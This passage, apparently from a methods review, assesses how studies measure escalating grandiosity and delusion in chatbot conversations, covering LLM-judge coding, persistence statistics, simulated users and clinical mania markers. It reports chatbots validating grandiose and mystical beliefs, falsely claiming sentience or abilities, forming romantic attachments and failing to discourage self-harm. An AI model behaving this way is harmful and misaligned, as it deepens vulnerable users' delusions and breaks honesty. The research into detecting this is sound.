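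The 37.5% is less reliable than the overall kappa suggests, because kappa for grand significance alone was only 0.24. People checked 20 messages for this code. The judge had marked 13 of them, and the majority agreed with it on four of those. If that held for all the logs, the true rate would be nearer 12%, although 13 messages are far too few to be sure. The people also disagreed with one another, and none of the 20 messages got a "yes" from all three.

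The evidence on mystical language is stronger. The judge found themes such as awakening, emergence and consciousness in 41.7% of the chatbots' messages, and people confirmed 13 of the 14 they checked. Such themes appeared about half as often in users' messages (19.3%).

As with Adler's figures for the Brooks transcript, there is no rate for ordinary users to compare these with. Everyone in the study reported harm, and Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe these conversations and cannot be used to identify delusional ones. Akpinar and colleagues found far fewer flags in everyday conversations than in these users' logs, but the eight behaviours they compared do not include grandiosity.

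### What the length of a conversation can tell

Moore and colleagues also tested whether a code predicts how much longer a conversation will last. For each code they fitted this equation to every message it could apply to:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the ratio of how much conversation follows a message with the code to how much follows a message without it at the same relative position. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either side. Grand significance was among the seven codes with the largest positive effects, along with the chatbot's false claims about its abilities and its sentience.

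Someone who is already absorbed may both stay longer and draw more grand talk from the chatbot. Nobody randomly assigned users to a chatbot that flattered them or one that did not, so we can't conclude that grand talk keeps people talking.

Another problem is that the regression in effect tests whether the code is more common in long conversations than in short ones. Once the fraction completed is fixed, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. Halfway through a conversation, 50 messages remain if the total is 100, and 500 remain if it is 1,000. The code could be more common in long conversations because grand language prolongs them, or because they give the chatbot more time to become grand, which would be escalation. Moore and colleagues mention both possibilities. Comparing messages at the same absolute position, such as the fiftieth, would come closer to separating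 them.

### Persistence from one reply to the next

Akpinar and colleagues tested whether flags cluster in time. They took the cascade's flags on the 705 DelusionEval conversations, which come from the same group of users, and for each behaviour calculated a ratio known as lift:

lift = chance of a flag on the next reply, given a flag on this one ÷ average chance of a flag on any reply

A lift of 1 would mean that one flag gives no information about the next reply. The lowest value was 3.6, for claims of emotion, and the highest was 7.3, for begging or urging the user to stay. Encouragement to violate privacy was too rare to include. Different behaviours also appeared together in a single reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would if unrelated.

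A second flag soon after the first is much less surprising than the average rate implies, so a monitor that treats successive flags as independent evidence will overreact. But the lift doesn't mean that one reply leads to the next. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 40% of replies in a tenth of conversations and in 1% of replies in the rest, and every reply within a conversation is an independent draw. The average rate is 4.9%. After a flag, the conversation is probably one of the high-rate ones, so the chance of another flag is 33%, a lift of 6.7 times the average rate. That is near the top of the observed range, even though the example has no trend and no influence between replies.

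Lift cannot detect a rise either, because it depends on how often two neighbouring replies both have a flag, and reversing the order of the replies does not change that number. A conversation that became steadily worse would have the same lift if its replies were reversed so that it became steadily better.

The caution about differences between conversations also applies to a result from the chat-log study. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Some of this is surely the chatbot answering in kind, but some must arise because certain conversations are romantic throughout.

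### How long one delusional message matters

A more elaborate analysis of the same nineteen users deals with part of this problem. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, which 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did. In their model, every delusional message gives a push to the messages that follow, and the push fades at a constant rate:

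influence after *t* turns = β × *e*^(−λ*t*)

Here β is the starting strength, λ is the speed of fading, and a turn is a message by the speaker being influenced. Each speaker can influence the other or themselves, which gives four pathways. Influence is measured in log-odds, so an influence of 1.25 multiplies the odds of another delusional message by *e*^1.25, or about 3.5. The table applies the formula to the published estimates.

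| Pathway | Starting strength | After one turn | After five turns | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 2.52 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 2.40 |

Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots. The chatbots' influence on users was weaker and lasted a little longer. Each speaker's messages also influenced that speaker's own later messages for several turns. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of these four influences.

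When Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to user, the model fitted the data far worse. They take this as support for a loop in which each side amplifies the other, but note that better prediction does not prove causation. A user's worsening mania could make both sides' messages more delusional without either side's messages causing the change in the other's. The model gives each user a separate baseline, so differences between users don't look like persistence. But it has no separate baseline for each conversation, so a user who discusses a holiday on Monday and faster-than-light travel on Tuesday could still create the appearance of persistence within each conversation.

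None of the model's sixteen parameters is a trend over the conversation. It does imply something about trends, though. Suppose the chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply and each endorsement adds 1 to a running total, which fades by about 24% per turn (λ = 0.27). After *n* replies the total is:

(1 − 0.763ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.763)

That is 1 after the first reply, 3.1 after the fifth and 3.9 after the tenth, and it never passes 4.2. Nearly all the rise in the chatbot's influence on itself would therefore happen within a dozen replies. The full loop could take longer to level off, because the user and the chatbot also influence each other in ways that make further delusional messages more likely. Even so, these half-lives suggest a fairly quick rise to a plateau rather than one that continues for weeks. If this account is right, a slope alarm running on the logged conversation of 5,067 messages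 would have had a rise to detect near the beginning and very little afterwards.

### Curves from simulated conversations

The clearest rises come from conversations between models. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, tended to move from philosophy to effusive gratitude and then to mystical language. A chatbot can therefore drift without a user's encouragement, but two copies of one model share the same tendencies and, unlike a person, neither gets bored or has to leave. The rising DelusionScores in the simulated café conversation and others like it also came from pairs of models.

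*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton University study, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ordinary ChatGPT website, to get closer to what users see, and through the API, the programmers' connection that most benchmarks use. It used the simulated seeker from *Spiral-Bench* and fourteen of that benchmark's opening prompts, which covered conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and home-made physics. For the website tests, research assistants pasted in the seeker's messages by hand. This gave 56 conversations, each with 20 user messages and 20 replies. Two people graded every reply for eight behaviours, rating their strength from 1 to 3.

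The two graders' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5, which also graded the replies, than with the other grader. Disagreement of that size adds more noise to a curve than to an average, because each point on the curve is based on only fourteen replies.

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still differed clearly in when they suggested outside help. Both did so about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth reply and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is better for a user whose beliefs are getting worse, yet the two models would have the same average. This is good evidence that averages can hide how a conversation changes, although the behaviour measured was protective and unrelated to grandiosity.

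Each escalation score records an increase, so if a chatbot earns the same positive score in all 20 replies, the conversation is escalating throughout. Adding the scores together would show how far it has escalated. On the website, GPT-5 averaged 0.28 per reply, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. A standard deviation larger than the average means that a few conversations accounted for much of the escalation.

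The audit also suggests that a curve measured in one month through one interface may not hold for a later month or a different interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour through the API, but in October the same endpoint showed roughly the reverse.

### Longer histories from real users

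A different design keeps real users' words and changes only how much of the conversation the chatbot is given. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used 589 stretches of conversation from eighteen of the nineteen users, each up to 20 messages long and chosen because it showed one of sixteen chatbot behaviours. At each user message, a newer model wrote a reply and an LLM judge scored it. The researchers then discarded the reply, so the next test continued from the original transcript. In a further experiment with GPT-5.4, they added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch.

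The model's behaviour changed with the extra history, although the user's latest words stayed the same. With 350 additional messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where it should have done so, up from 30.0%. A regression gives the approximate change for every 100 extra messages:

| Behaviour of the chatbot | Change per 100 extra messages |
|---|---|
| Romantic or friendly attachment to the user | +6 percentage points |
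| Delusional content, including mystical themes | +4 percentage points |
| Discouraging harm | −4 percentage points |
| Sycophancy, including grand significance | no clear change |
| Facilitating harm | no clear change |

This is the best evidence here that something rises with length. The regression allows for how often the original chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, so the effect is not only imitation of that behaviour. But a long history from one of these users differs from a short one in content as well as length, since it may contain a named companion, a shared mythology and hundreds of earlier endearments. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have to add equally long but harmless text, as *ContextEcho* did for coding sessions.

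The results don't show whether grandiosity escalates. Grand significance belongs to the sycophancy group, which did not clearly change. But GPT-5.4 was a poor model for detecting a change, because it attributed grand significance in only 6.7% of its replies, compared with 45.1% for GPT-4o and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same material. The researchers did not run the longer histories on either of those two models.

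The rises that did appear were slow. Four points per 100 messages comes to 1.6 points over a simulated conversation of 20 exchanges, which no benchmark of that length could distinguish from noise. Together with the quick plateau in the model of Mehta and colleagues, this suggests that the speakers are quickly influenced by each other's last few messages, while the chatbot becomes less cautious more slowly. A monitor that fits one straight line to a conversation would mix these two effects.

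The way the researchers chose the stretches can also create the appearance of escalation. They looked for passages that showed a behaviour strongly, and the replies before and after such a passage will usually show less of it. In the original transcripts, 81.8% of the replies in the stretches chosen for grand significance had it, more than twice the average for the logs as a whole. Journalists and lawyers choose excerpts in much the same way, so a published transcript that builds to a climax may come from a conversation whose intensity rose and fell repeatedly, with the excerpt ending at the highest point.

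### What large-scale data from Claude can and cannot show

AI companies have enough ordinary conversations to measure how often grandiosity and emotional intensity rise. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, a language model read the conversations and rated whether each could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. It rated the potential as severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

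The same tool groups similar conversations and writes a summary of each group. Some summaries describe Claude validating stories of persecution and grandiose spiritual identities, with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED". Others mention exchanges of a hundred messages or more. The summaries are useful for learning what kinds of conversation exist, but they are weak evidence of escalation because they don't measure how the language changes within any one conversation. A model that condenses a dramatic exchange into a paragraph may well describe it as building up, because stories usually do. Checking this would require scoring each message and seeing whether the scores rise where the summary implies they do.

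Sharma and colleagues measure an increase over months rather than over the turns of a conversation. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They are unsure why, but one possibility they suggest is that different people may have started leaving feedback. Even if Claude had changed, the share could have grown without any escalation within a single conversation.

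### Spirals that cross conversations

So far, "trend" has meant a trend within one conversation, but fourteen of the users in the Stanford logs supplied more than one conversation, and one supplied 984. The exports with time stamps cover about one to three years. Half of all the conversations had 14 messages or fewer.

According to a table in the preprint, twelve of the fourteen people had their longest chatbot conversation in the first half of their history. If their use had grown steadily more intense, their longest conversations should have come late. Length doesn't measure grandiosity, and a person may follow one very long conversation with dozens of short ones on the same subject. Still, the pattern looks more like an episode that intensifies and then subsides than a steady increase.

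Users also deliberately carried the spiral from one conversation to the next. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into each new conversation, revising it over time. Others devised coded phrases to check that they were still talking to the same companion. A conversation that opens with such a message starts at a high level, so its slope may be zero or negative. A monitor that starts over with each conversation will then find no rise, even though the user is further than ever from where they began.

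The remedy would be to follow each user across conversations, which is exactly the kind of record that critics of monitoring object to.

### Whether the trend adds anything to the level

To show that a trend is worth monitoring, a study would have to put it in competition with the level. The simplest version is a regression on conversations, or users, whose outcomes are known:

log-odds of harm = *a* + *b* × level + *c* × slope

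If *c* is clearly different from zero, and including the slope improves predictions for new users, the trend adds information. If *c* is near zero, a monitor could use the average alone. The test would need data on people who came to harm and people who did not, with scores for every message and a record of harm that does not come from those scores.

None of the studies described here runs that test. The Stanford logs come only from people who reported harm, so there is no comparison group without it. The simulated conversations show how the language changes over turns, but they involve no real users who could be harmed. Akpinar and colleagues favour combining flags across a conversation, but say that finding which patterns predict harm to users will take separate long-term research.

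The closest evidence on outcomes concerns the level rather than the trend. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for factors that might make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. Conversations where these factors were more severe more often contained signs of actual harm, such as a user having acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and this pattern mostly held from one grade of severity to the next. But the factors and the harm were both identified from the same text, and a user who talks more openly will reveal more of both. Asking users directly would not easily solve this, because they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with more potential for harm.

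In other studies, the level of the language has also been a more robust signal than its trend. In the DelusionScore simulations, removing the matching eliminated the rise with GPT-5 but not the result for level. In the work on Wikipedia quarrels, about four fifths of the warnings remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the comments.

Slopes are also harder to estimate. In a conversation of 14 messages, the chatbot writes about seven. If each reply has a 37.5% chance of a flag and there is no trend, the slope will still wander, with a standard error of 0.09 per reply:

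√(0.375 × 0.625) ÷ √28 ≈ 0.09

The 28 is the sum of the squared distances of the seven positions from their middle. In the steepest steady rise possible, the chance of a flag goes from 0% at the first reply to 100% at the seventh. That slope is 0.17 per reply, less than two standard errors from zero, so yes-or-no flags could not reliably detect even this rise in half of the conversations in the logs. With 100 replies, the standard error falls to 0.0017, and a rise of half a percentage point per reply would be easy to detect. Graded scores would help in short conversations if the grades are accurate.

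All this favours the level as the main signal, at least until somebody has done the comparison. But a level alarm can't go off until the language is already extreme, and the slope might give some warning early in a spiral, while the average is still low. Whether it would do so often enough to justify the extra alarms remains to be tested, and nineteen people's logs may already contain part of the answer. Some of the logs go back years before the delusions. If the users or their families could give the approximate date on which each belief took hold, researchers could check whether scores climbed more steeply in the preceding weeks than at other times for the same person.

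## Do the scores measure what they claim to?

A score can rise for reasons unrelated to the user's state of mind. The user may have changed the subject, or the language model doing the scoring may have given an answer it would not repeat. Psychologists call a score valid if it measures what its makers say it does, and reliable if it stays the same when nothing has changed. DelusionScore is reliable in the simplest sense, because its fixed formula always gives the same message the same number, but that doesn't make it valid.

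### Delusion or subject matter

Shimgekar and colleagues trained DelusionScore on two sets of Reddit forums whose writers certainly discuss different subjects and may also differ in mental state. Logistic regression puts weight on whatever separates the two sets, and subject is easy to detect from an embedding. The training data have good coverage of only two of the four possible combinations of mental state and subject.

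| | Writes about voices, unreality or being watched | Writes about physics, cooking or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional writer | Common, labelled delusion-related | Rare, labelled ordinary |
| Writer without delusions | Probably fairly common, but labelled delusion-related | Common, labelled ordinary |

Allan Brooks belongs in the top-right cell. He wrote about mathematics, physics and encryption, and some of the examples of ordinary language came from r/AskPhysics. DelusionScore might therefore rate a grandiose theory of physics as less delusional than a nurse's sober question about the voices a patient hears. Shimgekar and colleagues did not test such cases.

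The nine delusion-related forums they name include two on depersonalisation (the feeling that oneself or the world is unreal), several on hallucinations and paranoia, and one on excessive daydreaming. None is about mania or grandiose beliefs, and the only mood disorder covered is depression. People with depersonalisation usually know that the feeling is false, and daydreamers usually know that they are daydreaming. The classifier was therefore trained on many posts that were labelled delusion-related but written by people without delusions, and probably on very little grandiosity.

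Other researchers have trained classifiers on grandiosity itself. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* describes one for Reddit posts and notes that few studies have examined pathological grandiosity in longer posts like these. But narcissism is a lasting personality trait, so a classifier for it distinguishes between people. A monitor has to detect a change in one person over an evening or a month.

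The example conversations in *AI Psychosis* suggest that subject matter affects DelusionScore. In the conversation about a paycheck, the score drops from 0.39 to 0.10 when the user moves from the timing of a deal to bundles and tiered pricing, although neither message is delusional. In the café conversation, a message in which the café seems to have a real location scores 0.48, while a request to tell the story from another character's point of view scores 0.74. Most readers would probably give the first message the higher score. The printed messages are paraphrases, so the original wording may explain part of these differences.

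Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect the topics people in those forums prefer. One of their defences is the matching of delusion-group and comparison users. But they matched the people behind the simulated conversations, not the posts that trained the classifier. The matching also left an average gap of 0.10 standard deviations on each characteristic, and those characteristics included the 384 numbers of an embedding. DelusionScore depends on a weighted sum of 384 such numbers, so small gaps can add up. If the numbers were independent and equally weighted, and all differed by 0.10 in the direction that raises the score, the gap in their sum would be:

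0.10 × 384 ÷ √384 ≈ 2 standard deviations

This case is extreme, but the difference is about as large as the one between the two groups in the simulated conversations. Groups can therefore be well balanced on each characteristic and still differ greatly in overall subject matter.

The human ratings are better evidence for the scores because they concern messages from conversations. Two of the study's authors rated 100 messages on a five-point scale. When the researchers reduced both the ratings and the scores to two categories, they matched for 76% of the messages, with a kappa of 0.52. The errors were uneven. If the human ratings are taken as correct, DelusionScore classified about 32% of the ordinary messages as delusion-related, compared with roughly 6% of the ordinary forum posts in the earlier test. The 32% is based on only about 50 messages and could be off by about 13 percentage points,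 but the classifier clearly did worse on conversations than on posts. Agreement on two categories also doesn't establish that a message that scores 0.9 is more delusional than one that scores 0.7, which anyone reading a curve of the scores has to assume.

In a separate check of the trend, two people read 100 simulated conversations and judged whether the delusion-related language was decreasing. In 88% of cases, their answer matched the experimental condition (whether the chatbot had received the user's score and been told to respond accordingly). Readers can apparently see a difference in direction between the two conditions, although the chatbot's more careful replies could have given the condition away. The check also did not compare the readers' answers with the slope of each conversation.

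A stronger test would keep the subject roughly constant and vary the beliefs. Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, came closer by studying recordings from people who all had at least moderate persecutory ideas. Two clinical psychologists labelled 122 transcripts, and a third expert settled their disagreements. Three language models labelled the same transcripts by majority vote. Their F1 score for detecting whether a transcript contained a delusion was 0.872. F1 can be high without much skill when most cases are positive. If 70% of the transcripts contained a delusion, a program that always answered yes would score 0.82. Most of the delusions were persecutory, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models detect grandiosity.

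Chen and colleagues also found that a prompt needs to state what does not count as a theme. When the prompt listed only the themes' names, the models found most of the right ones but added many wrong ones, with precision between 0.52 and 0.60. Adding definitions, exclusion rules and examples raised precision to between 0.67 and 0.75. The same detailed prompt made the models worse at identifying the speaker's emotions, which people often imply without naming. A single prompt may therefore not suit both grandiosity and emotional intensity.

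One transcript shows how hard the judgement can be. The speaker suspected that people were searching for them online to find something to use against them, but added that it took a while to realise how irrational such thoughts were. The psychologists labelled this persecutory. One model gave the same label. Another rejected it on the grounds that someone who doubts a belief cannot be deluded, which would also have excluded Brooks, who also had doubts. When the researchers had the two models debate, the first changed its correct answer.

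### Whether one score can be trusted

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) measured how much a language model's scores vary when it repeats the same task. The study used 15 calls to a Polish call centre, 52 minutes in all, divided into 552 segments. Three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) estimated 213 metrics, from word counts to the caller's emotional arousal, using the audio and an accurate transcript. Each model did this four times with the same settings.

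The researchers then calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the differences between segments with the differences between repeated runs on the same segment:

ICC = (*B* − *W*) ÷ (*B* + (*k* − 1) × *W*)

Here *B* is the variation between segments, *W* is the variation between runs, and *k* is the number of runs. With *B* = 10, *W* = 1 and four runs, the ICC is 9 ÷ 13, or 0.69. A value of 1 means the runs agree perfectly, and Krzemińska and colleagues called 0.9 or more excellent. Only 31 of the 213 metrics (14.6%) reached 0.9 with all three models.

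That figure somewhat overstates the instability for a company that uses only one model. The three models had 46, 88 and 126 excellent metrics individually. Averaging several runs also makes the scores more stable, though a monitor that averages four runs costs four times as much. The formula for an average is (*B* − *W*) ÷ *B*, which gives 0.90 in the same example. When the researchers averaged four runs, 89 metrics were excellent with all three models.

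The table gives the single-run ICCs for the metrics closest to emotional intensity, certainty and trend.

| Metric | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence of the text | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Emotional intensity of the text | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Number of absolute words | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Slope of the emotional trajectory | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
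| Shift in arousal | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

The models were fairly consistent about how emotional a segment was, but not about how the emotion was changing. Some of this is unavoidable. Subtracting one noisy score from another removes what they share and keeps the errors of both. If two scores vary equally, each has reliability *r*, their correlation is *c* and their errors are independent, then:

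reliability of the difference = (*r* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Two scores with a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7 give a difference with a reliability of only 0.33.

The rest may be avoidable. The models seem to have calculated the slopes themselves, and they did not pick the same time points from one run to the next (the ICC for the time points ranged from 0.00 to 0.41). A monitor could instead ask the model only for the level at each turn and compute the slope in code.

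An alarm that depends on a single message can be wrong even when the scores are fairly repeatable. The typical error of one score is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − ICC). Suppose emotional intensity runs from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the ICC is 0.75, close to what the three models achieved. The typical error is then 1 point for one score and about 1.4 points for the difference between two. If a user goes from 4 to 6, scoring the same two messages again could easily show almost no rise. These errors largely cancel out over dozens of turns.

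These numbers apply only partly to chatbot conversations. Many of the least stable metrics describe pitch and other qualities of the voice, which typed messages don't have. Customer service calls may also vary less in emotion than a delusional spiral, and less variation between segments lowers the ICC even if the judge is equally consistent. Newer models may do better or worse. From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5, for example, engagement metrics became much more repeatable, while those meant for personalisation became less so.

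Values can also shift when the model changes. Of the 31 metrics that were stable everywhere, only nine had nearly the same values with all three models. A company that replaces its judge model with a newer one would need to recheck its alarm thresholds, even for metrics that both models measure consistently.

Turning off a model's randomness makes its answers repeatable but no more trustworthy. In preliminary tests on fourteen transcripts, Chen and colleagues found that GLM-4.6 had a perfect F1 score with randomness off but averaged 0.857 over five runs with it on. The perfect score was partly luck, and repeating the run with randomness off would not have revealed that.

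Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate, and it is hard to say what an accurate score for emotional intensity would be. Chen and colleagues' psychologists agreed on whether a delusion was present in 61.8% of transcripts, but on how intense the emotion was in only 29%. Guessing would produce 25% agreement on a four-level scale whose levels are equally common. Chen and colleagues left intensity out of their main analysis. Developers could probably get better ratings by asking people which of two messages is more intense, since people would not have to agree on where "moderate" ends.

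### Scripts and simulated users

To test a monitor, researchers need conversations in which they know when the escalation happens. Real ones are rare and private, so some researchers write their own. For *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), a clinician on the team wrote sixteen scripts, each with twelve user messages divided into the same four phases.

| User messages | Phase |
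|---|---|
| 1–3 | Everyday requests, with hints of loneliness, curiosity or anxiety |
| 4–6 | Early delusional ideas |
| 7–9 | Fixed beliefs and grandiosity |
| 10–12 | Plans to act on the beliefs |

The scripts come in pairs, one in which the user states the beliefs and harmful plans openly and one in which they are only implied. Au Yeung and colleagues ran the scripts with eight chatbots and had a language model grade the replies from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it). The average was 0.91 overall and 1.13 for grandiose and messianic themes, the highest of the three theme groups. Chatbots also did worse when the beliefs and plans were implicit. The test was meant to compare chatbots, and giving them all the same user messages makes that comparison fair.

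The fixed timetable is a serious problem for testing a monitor. With the phases numbered from 1 to 4, message number has a correlation of 0.97 with phase. A program that only counted messages would find the grandiose phase every time. A classifier trained on these scripts could learn the same shortcut if it received the message number or the length of the conversation so far. Every script also ends in delusion, so nobody can use the scripts to measure false alarms.

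The phases are also a hypothesis about how such cases develop, and Au Yeung and colleagues drew them up when most of the evidence came from press reports. In the Stanford logs, a conversation could begin at a high level because the user had pasted in a message to revive an old companion. A fairer set of scripts would include some that start high, some that calm down, and some that build to a harmless climax, such as a wedding speech or the last chapter of a fantasy novel.

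Simulated users vary more than scripts, but *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of research that finds language models too predictable, cooperative and well organised to imitate people faithfully. In customer service tests, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers gave more specific information, used less accusatory language and never became truly frustrated. AI agents completed 63.6% of their tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. If simulated users in a spiral are equally mild, they will understate how intense real messages become.

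Some simulators slip into the assistant's role. One in the customer service tests opened conversations by introducing itself as a customer service agent. In Shimgekar and colleagues' example of an ordinary user, the simulated user starts with the remark about a paycheck, but by the eighth message it is offering, as an assistant would, to tailor product bundles if the chatbot supplies a buyer profile. Over the same eight messages, DelusionScore falls from 0.45 to 0.06. If other simulated users in the comparison group also changed roles, part of that group's decline doesn't reflect how ordinary people talk to chatbots, but a single example cannot show how often this happened.

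Clinicians may not notice such problems when they judge short extracts. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), they judged simulated exchanges clearly artificial in only 1% of 488 ratings. But each exchange can be believable on its own even if grandiosity or emotional intensity rises more smoothly over the whole conversation than it would in a real one. To check, researchers would have to compare the distribution of slopes, pauses and reversals in simulated and real conversations, much as Wang and colleagues compared emotional curves in therapy sessions.

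*DelusionEval* replays real transcripts rather than inventing users, but Moore and colleagues found that the replies still depended on the test conditions. GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the original ones, although most of the originals whose model is known also came from GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen passages where the original replies were bad, so some improvement was to be expected. The original chatbots may also have had company instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test did not reproduce.

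A monitor of the user's messages would not have this problem, since those messages are real. But the passages all come from eighteen people, who contributed between 3 and 99 each. If one person's passages appeared in both the training and the test data, a classifier could succeed by recognising that person's companion or favourite theory. Researchers should therefore split the data by person, not by conversation. Anonymisation also sometimes inserted full names with professional titles into casual chats, and a classifier might learn to treat those as a sign of delusion.

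### Clinical scales and the language of mania

Clinicians rate the severity of mania with instruments such as the Young Mania Rating Scale, which has eleven items. One covers what the patient talks about, from questionable plans through special projects and intense religiosity to grandiose ideas and delusions. Others cover sleep, energy, irritability and appearance. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), for psychosis, has thirty items, including one for grandiosity. Both require a clinician to interview the patient. *Voice analysis as an objective state marker in bipolar disorder* describes the mania scale as a gold standard but warns that its ratings are subjective. Even a perfect text monitor could therefore match only some of the items, and would not fully agree with clinicians' ratings on those.

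*Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder* (Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of how patients speak. In mania, people speak fast, are hard to interrupt, jump between ideas, repeat words and make more grammatical errors. Most of the studies were about recognising a patient's current mood state, and few were about predicting the next one. Few findings had been replicated. Zaher and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not yet good enough for clinicians to use these markers to predict relapses or monitor treatment.

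Many of the markers are also missing from typed chat, which has no pitch or loudness. The review excluded social media posts and other written texts because their writers had probably edited them. Chatbot users can also edit their messages, and they sometimes paste in text that the chatbot wrote, so a score for the user's language may partly measure the chatbot's.

One study in the review examined speech closer to the language of spirals. Baki and colleagues (2022) recorded 46 patients with bipolar disorder and 49 healthy people describing pictures and doing tasks that evoked emotions. Manic patients spoke incoherently and used many religious terms. A classifier identified the patients' mood states with an average recall of 64.8%, which is well above chance for three states but far too low to identify mania from one conversation.

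Another study suggests a monitor should learn from each person separately. Pan and colleagues (2018) analysed phone calls from 21 patients who had been manic. One widely used classifier could tell a single patient's manic calls from their normal ones, but failed when the researchers combined calls from several patients. A second classifier did better on the combined data. If typed language behaves similarly, a threshold that works for one user may not work for another.

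For psychosis, researchers have mostly studied the form of language rather than its content. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* reviews three studies that predicted which people at high risk would become psychotic. The predictive signs were incoherent speech, simple grammar, saying little of substance, and words about voices and sounds. One study reached 79% accuracy and another 90%. None of these signs is grandiosity, and they might not appear in a delusional spiral. The cases Morrin's team analysed showed no disordered thinking, and Brooks's messages seem to have been coherent. The best-established language markers of psychosis could therefore miss the users a chatbot company is most worried about.

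Measures of the form of speech correlate only weakly with delusional beliefs. *Towards a scalable approach to assess speech organization across the psychosis-spectrum* turned transcripts into networks, in which each word is a point and a line joins each word to the next. It then compared features of the networks, such as how often the same connection recurs, with people's answers to a questionnaire about delusional ideas. With accurate manual transcripts, the strongest correlation was 0.16, so that feature explained less than 3% of the variation in the answers. Nine features had a statistically significant correlation with the answers with manual transcripts, but only two did with automatic ones, and only one feature did with both. Analyzing voice chat would introduce the same transcription problem.

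Chatbot conversations have had less clinical scrutiny. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were, and their ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of an LLM judge. One psychiatrist who rated whole conversations agreed with the judge more closely, at 0.73 on a version of the ICC. According to the study, the judge was at least as reliable as another clinician would have been. But the clinicians rated chatbots in simulated conversations, so the comparison cannot show whether a high score means a real user is or will become ill.

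The studies that produced DelusionScore, Microsoft's cascade and the Stanford codes did not compare their scores with clinical examinations of the users, later diagnoses or hospital admissions. Shimgekar and colleagues list a comparison with PANSS as future work and warn that a lower DelusionScore does not mean weaker delusions. The harm the Stanford users reported is closer to an outcome, but those logs have no comparison group.

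The study that would settle the matter might look like CALIBER, which Anmella, De Prisco and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Analysis in Bipolar Disorder*, describe. It records people with bipolar disorder when they are well, during episodes and as they recover, in order to relate features of their speech to the severity of their symptoms. A chatbot version could ask volunteers to share their conversations for a year and have a clinician rate their mania every month. The researchers would then correlate two differences:

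(language score − that person's average score) and (mania rating − that person's average rating)

Subtracting the averages matters because a score can distinguish people without tracking changes in any of them. Someone who always writes grandly and has frequent manic episodes would raise the ordinary correlation even if their language never changed. A monitor meant to detect a rise needs the correlation that remains after the subtraction.

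### Errors that fall on particular groups

A marker can even rise with symptom severity in some people and fall in others. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues (2024), whose study is also in Zaher and colleagues' review, analysed phone calls from 51 patients with bipolar disorder. As mania became more severe, men's speech became louder, faster and more energetic, while women's became quieter, lower and less clear. A monitor that treated loud, energetic speech as a sign of mania would have worked for the men, but its scores would have fallen as the women's mania worsened. Its average performance might still have looked acceptable.

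The religious vocabulary that Baki and colleagues found in mania is a more direct problem for text monitors, because a classifier that learned it as a marker would raise the scores of preachers, theology students and anyone who habitually thanks God. Dialect and slang could cause similar errors. In some groups of friends, calling someone a king or a genius is an ordinary compliment, and "I'm literally dying" means something was funny. A rater from outside the group may misread such phrases, and a model trained on that rater's labels would repeat the mistake.

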